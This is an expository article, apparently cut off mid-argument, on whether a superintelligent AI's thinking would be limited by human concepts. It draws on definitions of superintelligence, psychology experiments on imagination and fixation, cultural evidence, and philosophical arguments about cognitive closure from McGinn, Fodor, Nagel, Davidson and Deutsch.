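# Whether advanced AI's thinking is bounded by human conceptual limits

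## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human performance, including that of large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who write about such systems often assume they would think of things no person could. Human imagination is limited because memory holds only so much at once, habit pulls new ideas towards old ones, and language and culture supply most of the concepts people think with. A superintelligence might escape those limits, or it might inherit them, since engineers train today's AI systems largely on human writing. Even a system with better ideas than ours could carry them out only with the materials, skills and organisation it could obtain.

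The definition above follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Google DeepMind published in June and has since revised. The report illustrates the definition with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them and finish perhaps ten times faster. The group is limited to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and a group that could build a superintelligence and give it the problem could match any bar. Systems with one superhuman skill, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set a lower bar, the best individual human brains.

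Both definitions concern performance and don't require the system to have any concept that people lack, so a machine could qualify by doing familiar kinds of thinking on an enormous scale. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether superhuman results would come from new concepts or only from speed and memory.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

There are two competing answers to what would limit such a system. The first, which can be called the imagination view, is that a superintelligence would lack the cognitive and cultural constraints on human imagination, and so would reach ideas that nobody could anticipate. Computer hardware gives this view some support. Genewein and colleagues list working memory among the advantages of digital systems, along with processing speed and the ability to copy a system together with everything it has learned. But they also report a concern raised by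 the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form abstractions because they can communicate only through a narrow channel. If he is right, removing that limit could also remove a source of concepts, because a machine without it may form no abstractions, or may form very different and less coarse ones.

The other answer, the means view, is that any agent is limited mainly by its resources, skills and organisation. Terrorism research offers human examples. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, found that groups seeking to destroy humanity have had far more ambition than capability, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* lists technological, organisational and financial resources among the things such groups would need. Machines face shortages too, because an experiment that no simulation can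 replace runs in real time, and building things takes energy and materials however clever the builder is.

A person can hold both views at once, because one is about having ideas and the other is about carrying them out. Isaac Newton had the idea of an artificial satellite when he described how a cannonball, fired fast enough from a high mountain, would circle the Earth. Nobody had a rocket that could put an object into orbit until 1957, more than two centuries later.

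The views conflict over which shortage mainly limits an agent, meaning which one stops it first in a given case. The shortages also interact, since a better idea can reduce the means a task requires, and people got many of their ideas by using laboratories and telescopes. Genewein and colleagues make this point about physics, where an AI might propose new laws at digital speed but would have to wait for experiments to test them.

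### New, inaccessible and costly concepts

A concept is a way of grouping or relating things that a mind can apply to new cases. Force is an example. Before Newton, people pushed carts, drew bows and watched apples fall, and they had words for pushing and for weight. But they had no concept of a single quantity that changes the motion of the cart, the bow, the apple and the Moon according to one rule (F = ma in modern notation).

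In 1600, force in this sense was a *new concept*, one that no human had yet held but that humans could learn, as schoolchildren now do. An *inaccessible concept* is one that no human could hold, however well taught. Dogs presumably have a similar limit, since a dog can catch a ball but could never learn the concept of force in F = ma. Nobody can state an example for humans, because stating a concept requires grasping it. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Their term for this kind of limit is cognitive closure, which means that a mind's make-up prevents it from grasping some concept or theory.

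A *hard-to-find concept* is one that a mind could hold but is unlikely to find, because the search takes too much time or computation. The concept of force was both new and hard to find. A concept can be both because "new" depends on who has already held it, while "hard to find" depends on the search.

Genewein and colleagues use the same period for a thought experiment in which a present-day model is trained on as much text as now, but only on text from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, and they hold that current models have no mechanism for discovering "force" from scratch. Their argument concerns the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human products cannot go beyond the concepts those products contain. Even if the model failed, we would not know whether it could never form the concept or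 would just need to search for much longer. More computing power would help only in the second case.

Popular statements of the imagination view often overlook this difference. Fast Company's opinion piece *Humans should fear AI not for the reasons we imagine* predicts millions of solutions that no human could conceive, and compares them with the thousand pictures that the image generator Midjourney can produce in minutes. It attributes these solutions to statistics and time. Such volume can produce ideas that would take humans a lot of time or effort to reach, but it gives no reason to expect ideas that are inaccessible to them.

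A contributor to an online discussion of Bostrom's work, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, raised the possibility that humans could access anything a computer could think, only very slowly, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out every step of any computation. But a clerk who follows the rules line by line for a billion years need not understand what the result is about, and could not apply it to a new case without starting the calculation again. By the definition used here, the clerk does not hold the concept. Someone who counts the clerk and the paper together as one thinker will disagree.

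### Boden's three kinds of creativity

How new concepts arise is a separate question from who could hold them. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new to human history. A child who works out for herself something that Euclid proved is creative only in the first sense.

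*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Boden's other two kinds depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that people usually learn from their culture, such as the sonnet or a theory in chemistry. *Exploratory* creativity finds something that the space already allowed. Genewein and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sae Dol. The move surprised expert commentators, although the rules of Go had always permitted it. *Transformational* creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think what they previously could not. Relativity is a standard example, and Newton's concept of force is another.

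When Boden calls ideas outside an existing space unthinkable, she means unthinkable until somebody changes the space. Once Newton had changed it, he could teach the result to others. Her claim is therefore weaker than the claim that some concepts are inaccessible.

Boden (2009) says in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. Her examples of transformation are evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their own rules and breed from the best results. In the programs that make images, a person picks the best ones at each generation.

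The AI researcher Alan Bundy, in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), objected that exploring and transforming are less distinct than Boden makes them. Rugby players explore what the rules allow. The sport's governing board transforms that space when it changes the rules, but it does so by exploring a higher space of possible rule changes, guided by safety and excitement. When a program alters its own rules, a human programmer has usually already built the higher space, which is the hard part. Bundy's point also applies to any claim that an AI has gone beyond human concepts, since one has to ask who supplied the range of possible changes. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* addresses the related problem of making Boden's idea precise enough to test. Without an agreed description of the space, critics can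 call the same discovery either exploration or transformation.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours (summarized for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5*). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom explains this difference in quality by comparing it to the gap between other animals and people.

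Only quality superintelligence could require different concepts. A natural philosopher of 1600 who thought a million times faster than his colleagues would get through a century of thought in under an hour. He might well arrive at the concept of force, provided he could get observations quickly enough in a world that seemed almost frozen to him. A collective of a million such philosophers at ordinary speed would have a similar advantage on any problem they could divide among themselves. Both would find it easier to reach concepts that take a lot of work, but neither could reach concepts that a human-type mind cannot hold. A quality superintelligence might hold such concepts. Its definition leaves room for doubt, however, because it covers tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and a task can be impossible in practice merely because its concepts take too much work to reach.

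Bostrom argues that the difference matters less in the long run, since each form could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Yorick Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, found this an odd conclusion about an intelligence that is merely faster. His doubt is reasonable if designing a better kind of mind takes a concept that human-type minds cannot hold, because running faster would not supply it. But evolution produced human minds without using any concepts, so trial and error on a large enough scale might also produce a better kind of mind.

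### How AI systems learn

Most current language models are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Pretraining* means training a model to predict large amounts of existing data, mostly made by humans. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then computes the log-loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If *p* was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

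To predict a physics textbook well, a model has to learn a good deal of physics. But its target is what people wrote, so where the textbook is wrong, the best prediction repeats the error.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its attempts. The system tries a chess move or a proof, the result of the game or an automatic checker provides a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. These can be choices no human has ever made. In *self-play*, the system improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go and other board games this way, used a neural network to guide its search through possible moves, then trained the network on the search results so that each round started from better guesses. The method needs a reward that can be computed, which is easy for Go but hard for a theory of physics.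 For language models, developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a pretrained model, whose early attempts follow human patterns.

That starting point acts as a *prior*, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees evidence. A good prior makes search feasible; even strong chess engines examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Genewein and colleagues point out that a prior also has a drawback. A soft constraint makes some concepts harder to learn by giving certain hypotheses very little weight, though more data or computation can overcome it. A hard constraint excludes hypotheses entirely, so the learner can't reach those concepts with any amount of computation.

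An *internal representation* is a pattern of activity in a model that encodes a feature of its input or task. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers as it processes an input, and researchers look for regularities in those lists. Suppose a network trained on films of colliding balls contained a pattern that grew with the force of each collision. Researchers could test for it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the force from the numbers, and then altering the pattern to see whether the network's predictions changed to match. If they did, the network would be using something like "force" without having a word for it. To count as a concept, the pattern would also have to work in new cases, such as a falling apple.

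### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychologists can ask people to invent things and measure how closely the results resemble what those people already knew. These experiments show what people tend to imagine, but they cannot easily separate habit from incapacity, and they provide no direct evidence about a mind built differently. Philosophical argument can establish whether the idea of an inaccessible concept makes sense, but not how many such concepts there are or whether any of them would matter in practice.

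Mathematical theory covers every possible learner of a given type, including those nobody has built, but it is far removed from practice. Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large, yet programs that use approximations play extremely well.

The main difficulty with trained models is interpreting the results. A success may come from something in the training data, and a failure may be specific to one model and disappear in its successor. People also write the tests using their own concepts, and Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test for general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem. Looking inside a model avoids some of these difficulties, since a researcher may find a pattern that matches no human concept. The pattern could still be a quirk that the model never uses,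 or something people could learn quickly.

Discoveries are the best evidence that an AI system can reach new concepts, because experts can check them against the historical record. But they are poor evidence about whether it can reach concepts humans cannot understand. If mathematicians come to understand an AI's idea, it was evidently accessible to humans, and if they don't, they may only need more time.

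Studying cases in which people or AI agents tried to act on an idea can show which shortage stopped them, but not what they would have done with an idea that never occurred to them.

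## Experimental and historical evidence on the limits of human imagination

Psychologists have measured how closely people's new ideas resemble the ideas they already have. In 1994 Thomas Ward asked people to invent animals that might live on a distant planet. The creatures tended to have eyes, legs and a left side that mirrored the right, even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination. He called this tendency structured imagination and also found it in the work of science-fiction writers.

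A later version of the task examined where such creatures come from. Thirty students each listed the first 20 animals they could think of, and 71 others drew an alien animal and explained what had influenced them. Forty-five of the 71 named at least one particular Earth animal. Of the 32 kinds they named, 29 were on the first group's lists. People most often built on the animals that came to mind most readily, and encouraging them to be as creative as possible did not remove the pattern. Ward argues that people usually retrieve a familiar example and alter it because inventing from nothing takes effort.

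*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in these experiments bring familiar examples to mind. The word "animal", for instance, already suggests legs and a mouth. The objection weakens any claim about what people can imagine, but not Ward's account of what they usually do, since most real requests for new ideas also use familiar words. *Naming the animals that come to mind* (2010) reports that when people from different cultural groups listed animals, they organised the category in much the same way, but the animals that stood out depended on their culture and their experience of nature.

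### Fixation and practised methods

Seeing an example can narrow people's ideas further. David Jansson and Steven Smith showed this in 1991 in experiments with student designers, described in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017). The tasks included designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students saw a picture of an existing design and half saw only the problem. Students who saw the picture reused its features abnormally often on all four problems tested, according to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*. Jansson and Smith had built flaws into the pictured designs, some of which contradicted the instructions, and students copied the flaws even after being told to avoid them.

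Later results were less uniform. When Terry Purcell and John Gero repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not, so professional training may matter. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg eliminated the effect by telling people not to reuse the bad features. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso add that most of this research covers the early stages of designing physical products, and that earlier solutions can inspire designers as well as constrain them.

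Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of 1942 are a cleaner test, because each problem has a known best answer. The solver has three unmarked jars and must measure a target amount of water. In one problem from the version used in *Mind the Trap*, the jars hold 14, 163 and 25 units and the target is 99. The solver fills the second jar, then uses the others to pour off 14 units once and 25 units twice (163 − 14 − 25 − 25 = 99). After several problems of this form, the solver gets one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is simpler.

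Luchins tested thousands of people. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two such problems used the long method (Shulman, 1951, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*). In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to do between 0 and 40 practice problems. With no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two test problems. After one practice problem only 22% did, and after ten nobody did. The next problem had only a short solution, and 57% of the students who had done 40 practice problems got it wrong, compared with 5% of those who had done none. Each group had only about 14 people, so the percentages are rough, but the trend is strong.

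All of these students could subtract one small number from another. Practice had made an easy idea hard to notice, so they failed through lack of search rather than lack of capacity. Shulman partly defends the students, arguing that someone who has practised the long method can apply it in seconds and might lose time by stopping to look for a shorter one. That defence doesn't apply to the problem that the long method can't solve. Luchins reduced the effect by about 55% in some groups with the instruction "don't be blind". *Einstellung defused* reports a significant reduction in the effect when people handled real jars at a sink, although Shulman says that Luchins had little success when he tried real jars.

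Shulman found a similar tendency in rats. He forced ten of them to run a zigzag route to food about fifty times, and they kept choosing it after he reopened a short, direct path they had used before. Since people and rats share this tendency, it probably comes from learning by repetition, which is also how machines learn.

### Working memory

People can break a habit, but they have much less control over the size of their working memory, which holds information while they think. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people could hold about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything a person remembers as one unit. The letters C, I and A are one chunk to someone who knows of the CIA and three to someone who doesn't. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing items or combining them into larger units, and concluded that the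 underlying limit averages about four chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) still puts it at three or four.

The number depends partly on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, nearly six for concrete words and only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. Researchers also disagree about why people can hold so little at once. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think people spread a shared resource over any number of items and remember each less precisely as the number grows.

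In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables a person can relate to one another at once, a limit closer to thinking than to storage. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, two variables interact. If icing changes that difference, three do. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, so five give 32.

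The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. They saw bar graphs and had to complete descriptions of what the graphs showed. To separate complexity from quantity, Halford's team compared, for example, one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, people did no better than chance.

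In the same press release, Halford concluded that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians, however, work with spaces of five or more dimensions every day. They use symbols and go one step at a time, whereas Halford's task was deliberately made hard to divide into steps. In a reply to critics of his theory, he tied the limit to the relations a person must process in a single decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people can take in at once, but much weaker evidence of what they can learn, because learning often turns several relations into one chunk. A physics student who has the concept of force no longer has to think separately about the cart, the bow and the apple.

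A machine with a larger working memory could consider more variables together, and might notice regularities that people miss.

### Number words among the Pirahã

Many of the chunks people use come from their language. For example, the language of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, has no exact number words. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Peter Gordon asked a handful of Pirahã villagers to put down as many objects as he had laid out. They did well with two or three objects but made larger errors as the number grew.

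In a 2008 study, Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues tested 14 Pirahã speakers. They found that a word earlier researchers had translated as "one" did not mean exactly one, since some speakers used it for as many as six objects when the experimenters were removing objects from a larger set. The speakers could match a visible row of thread spools with the same number of balloons, even for large sets, but they made mistakes when the experimenters hid the spools before they responded. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words help people keep track of exact quantities in memory, and that people can recognise equal quantities without them.

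Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed this in 2012. The Pirahã speakers they tested could not reliably match sets larger than three, even with both rows in view. They suggested that Frank's participants had done better because Madora had earlier introduced invented number words in that village. If Everett and Madora are right, people need number words even to recognise exact quantities above three. But their explanation also implies that learning such words helps Pirahã speakers match larger sets, so exact number would be a concept they lacked but could acquire.

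Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that eight months of evening classes had not taught Pirahã adults to count to ten, which he attributed to their culture and not to a lack of intelligence. The classes had no comparison group, so his report can't settle why the adults failed. English speakers also do badly on some of the number tasks given to the Pirahã when experimenters stop them from counting under their breath. The need for number words therefore seems to come from how people in general keep track of quantity.

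A model trained on human text gets number words and everything else people have written about number. Its analogous weakness would involve anything that no written language yet has a word or symbol for, and nobody can list those gaps in advance.

### Lost technology and the size of populations

A culture can also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived the island had perhaps 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago.

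The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that isolation caused the losses. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *z* is average skill, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how widely copies vary and *N* is the number of learners. More learners mean a better chance that someone improves on the model. Skill rises only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with α/β = 5, about 83 people are enough. For a hard one with α/β = 9, the threshold is about 4,550, and a population of 4,000 would slowly lose the skill. (These ratios are illustrations, not measurements.)

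Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on their environment and how often they move than on population size, so Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other foods were more nourishing. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that Henrich's result depends on doubtful assumptions, including that learners can identify and copy the best practitioner, and judged the archaeological support for a population effect weak. The Tasmanian record alone cannot show whether a small population caused the loss of tools, because it is a single case and nobody observed what led people to stop using them.

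Comparisons between islands give the idea more support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten societies of Oceania. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The relation between population and tools is loose, however. The Trobriand Islands had over five times as many people as Tikopia but only 19 kinds of tools to Tikopia's 22. With only ten societies, one exceptional case could also affect the result.

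Laboratory experiments can vary group size directly. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The larger groups were better at keeping the net design from deteriorating. In 2016, however, Derex and Boyd found that groups of six reached more complex solutions when their members were only partly connected, because subgroups explored different paths before combining their results. Members of fully connected groups tended to settle early on the same path.

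Computers can store a skill without the copying errors in Henrich's model, and a developer can run many copies of one system. But identical copies would resemble a large, fully connected population that starts with the same ideas, so they might explore only a narrow range of ideas even if they preserved everything.

### Taboo trade-offs

Norms restrict people in a different way, by penalizing those who openly consider some ideas. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They use the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between a sacred value, such as a child's life, and a secular one, such as money.

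In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy called Johnny or on other hospital needs. Others read about an administrator who could save only one of two boys. Participants disapproved strongly when the first administrator chose the other hospital needs. They also judged him more harshly if he chose to save Johnny after long thought than if he did so at once, as though considering the alternative were itself wrong. When the choice was between two boys, participants judged the administrator more favourably if he thought about it for a long time.

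The economic question is ordinary, since a million dollars spent elsewhere in a hospital may also save lives. Participants evidently understood the trade-off, because they objected to it. Tetlock measured how people judge someone who considers a forbidden option, so his results are only indirect evidence of how often people avoid such thoughts in private. But they suggest why a group might leave an option unexamined even when every member could think of it. Some of these norms also protect people, and an agent that ignored them would be more imaginative only in the sense of considering more options.

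### Simultaneous discovery

Independent thinkers often reach the same idea at about the same time, which suggests that individual imagination is not the main thing that determines when ideas appear. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and concluded that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton later examined 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and the rest more.

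Chance can produce the same pattern, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out. In his model, 1,000 discoveries hang like ripe apples and 1,000 researchers each pick one at random. On average, about 368 apples go unpicked, 368 are picked once and 264 are picked at least twice. Coincidences would thus be common even though more than a third of the available discoveries had been missed. Price still assumed that the apples were ripe, so he agreed with Ogburn and Thomas that ideas depend on earlier ones, but in his model no particular discovery is inevitable.

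Counting simultaneous discoveries also requires deciding when two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn examined 12 people who had grasped parts of the idea of energy conservation, mostly between 1830 and 1850, and found that they had not all been saying the same thing. Historians also tend to notice simultaneous discoveries more than ideas that occurred to nobody. Probability theory took a long time to appear even though its parts were available. People had gambled with dice for thousands of years, and the arithmetic required is simple, but Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat did not work out the basis of the theory until 1654. Gerolamo Cardano had got part of the way a century earlier, in a book that was not published until 1663.

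A machine trained on the books available in 1850 would have had Malthus's work, as Darwin and Wallace did. But it would have lacked what they learned from years of collecting specimens in South America and, in Wallace's case, the Malay Archipelago, except for what someone had written down.

### Which constraints a machine might inherit

The answers in the last column of this table are inferences, since none of the experiments or historical cases above tested a machine. These answers assume a system that learns mainly from human text.

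| Constraint | Main cause | Would a machine trained on human text plausibly inherit it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Building new ideas from familiar examples | Habit, accumulated knowledge | Probably. Pretraining favours whatever is common in the text. |
| Copying features of an example just seen | Habit | Plausibly, since such systems also respond to what is in front of them. A developer can run a fresh copy that has not seen the example. |
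| Persisting with a practised method | Habit | Plausibly, if training rewards one method often enough. |
| Holding about four chunks at once | Biology | Not directly. The concepts in the text may still reflect the limit, because people with small working memories made them. |
| Relating about four variables at once | Biology | Not directly, though the text contains few worked examples of relations that people cannot follow. |
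| Difficulty with exact quantities without number words | Language | Not for number, which the text covers thoroughly. Possibly for things that no language yet describes. |
| Losing skills in small or isolated groups | Accumulated knowledge | Mostly not, since stored copies do not decay. Skills that nobody wrote down would be missing from the start. |
| Avoiding taboo trade-offs | Norms | Partly. The text contains the norms, and developers add rules of their own, but they can also train a system to ignore both. |
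| Needing earlier ideas as parts | Accumulated knowledge | Yes at the start. Less so if the system can make its own observations and build on its own results. |

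## Philosophical arguments about concepts a mind cannot have

Habit, language and culture make some ideas unlikely to occur to people, but people can usually learn these ideas once somebody explains them. Several philosophers argue that the structure of the human mind also rules out some concepts permanently, so that no explanation could convey them. If they are right, a mind with a different structure might hold some of these concepts.

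### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), gave the most detailed argument of this kind. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. His example is whatever property of the brain explains why brain activity comes with conscious experience. He calls this property P and argues roughly as follows:

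1. P exists and is natural, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. People could form a concept of P only through introspection, through perceiving the brain, or through inference from what they perceive.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. The senses present things in space, and no spatial property of the brain would explain why it is conscious.
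5. Inference stays too close to what people perceive. They reached the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects.
6. Therefore people can never form a concept of P.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the second premise is doubtful. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind might solve the problem if it formed all its concepts independently of both. Humans already use mathematics to describe things they cannot picture. Physicists represent the state of an electron with complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and they did not arrive at this description by picturing the electron. McGinn would need to show that mathematics cannot help humans understand P.

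He supports the fourth premise by asking readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts they will fail. Their failure would be evidence about what people can imagine now. People once had similar trouble imagining how ordinary matter could be alive.

McGinn's argument implies that a superintelligence that thought like a human, only faster, would still be baffled by the problem of consciousness. He says that our descendants would be baffled however large their frontal lobes grew, so long as they formed their concepts of the brain and consciousness from perception and introspection. He distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that are closed only to some minds, as arithmetic is to armadillos, and he leaves open which kind this one is. Jerry Fodor wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn in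 the London Review of Books, that either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are smart in the wrong way, and that these may be the same thing. In McGinn's account they differ, because greater intelligence of the same kind would not help.

### Fodor and Chomsky on built-in structure

Fodor's own argument was more general. He argued that every finite thinking system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are thoughts it cannot think. This would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person, although the excluded thoughts might differ.

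Fodor's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a mind has a structure to the claim that some thoughts are closed to it. A universal computer also has a fixed design, yet it can run any program if it has enough memory. Fodor therefore has to show that the human mind has a more restrictive design, and he tried to do so with a theory of learning. If people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis and testing it, they must already be able to express the hypothesis, so learning cannot give them a more powerful set of concepts than they started with. But this theory also implies that people are born with the materials for every concept they will have. For much of his career Fodor accepted that nearly all everyday concepts are innate, which most of his colleagues found hard to believe.

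The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He considers it a truism that any biological creature faces mysteries. He also argues that limits make achievement possible. In his theory, children can learn a language from scattered examples because they consider only a narrow range of grammars. This restriction would also prevent them from learning some other possible languages in the same way.

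The narrow range that Chomsky describes works as a prior, but it may be only a soft constraint, since adults can study an artificial language that no child would pick up naturally. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) accepts that human biology constrains science but argues that philosophers often infer cognitive closure from this without good reason.

The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary argument. Brains use a lot of energy, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children, so we should not expect natural selection to have given us the ability. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, answer with a story about extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and predict that they will never understand curved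 space-time. The prediction would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since then. Human abilities evidently reach far beyond the tasks for which natural selection favoured them, but the story does not show how far.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Wolpert's questions

Thomas Nagel points out in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some people are permanently unable to understand things that others know. He imagines a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. Nobody there could understand general relativity, but it might still be true. Anyone there who suspected that some truths were permanently beyond all of them would be right. Nagel concludes, without relying on any theory of how the mind works, that we could be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

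Nagel's example makes a good case that inaccessible truths are possible, but it gives no evidence that there are any for us, because he stipulates that the nine-year-olds will never develop further. Most real nine-year-olds do, and nobody knows whether adult humans have reached a comparable ceiling or could keep learning indefinitely with enough time and help.

The physicist David Wolpert asks how we would notice such a limit. His essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) describes human language as "horribly limited". Mathematics and science, like language, consist of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert asks whether it is a lucky coincidence that reality fits into such strings, or whether people cannot conceive of the parts that do not fit.

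His question weakens the most common argument for optimism, that science has succeeded so often, without showing that any such parts exist. People can list only the problems they have managed to state, so the list would look much the same whether or not there were others they could not state. Digital computers also work with finite strings of symbols, so if this format is the limit, today's AI systems share it. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert ends by suggesting that humans might get past their limits by contacting an alien intelligence or building a hyper-computer.

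### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues from what it takes to recognise a language:

1. A mind whose concepts were all alien to us would have a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To recognise its behaviour as language, we would have to credit it with detailed beliefs and intentions.
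3. We could not work out those beliefs and intentions without translating its words.
4. So nothing could show us both that it had a language and that the language was wholly untranslatable.

Davidson considers an objection involving two invented languages. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. Then we seem to have found an alien set of concepts. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

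At most, this shows that we could never recognise a totally alien mind. To conclude that no such mind could exist, we would have to assume that nothing exists unless we could recognise it, and Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds gives us reason to doubt that. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes a different step, arguing that alternative conceptual schemes could exist even if every language were translatable.

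An AI system could share nearly all of our concepts and still have a few that are inaccessible to us. George Wrisley's reconstruction of Davidson's argument, *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, treats such partial failures of translation separately. Davidson holds that a translator has to assume broad agreement with the speaker to get started. When a sentence then comes out strangely, she cannot be sure whether the speaker has a different concept or merely a different belief. This makes unfamiliar concepts hard to identify, but it does not show that there are none.

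Davidson also says that he will neglect possible asymmetries, which are what matter here. A physicist can put everything a five-year-old says into her own words, but the child cannot do the same for the physicist. Similarly, an AI system trained on human text might understand all of our sentences while we understood only some of its sentences. We would easily recognise that it had a language, because we could translate most of it.

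### Running a computation and having a concept

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. He holds that other minds could have more speed and memory than ours, but that we can make up the difference with tools. He thinks that claiming part of nature lies beyond human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

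One common version of the argument goes like this:

1. Everything that happens in a mind is a computation.
2. A person with pen, paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can carry out whatever computation happens in any mind.
4. So a person can understand whatever any mind understands.

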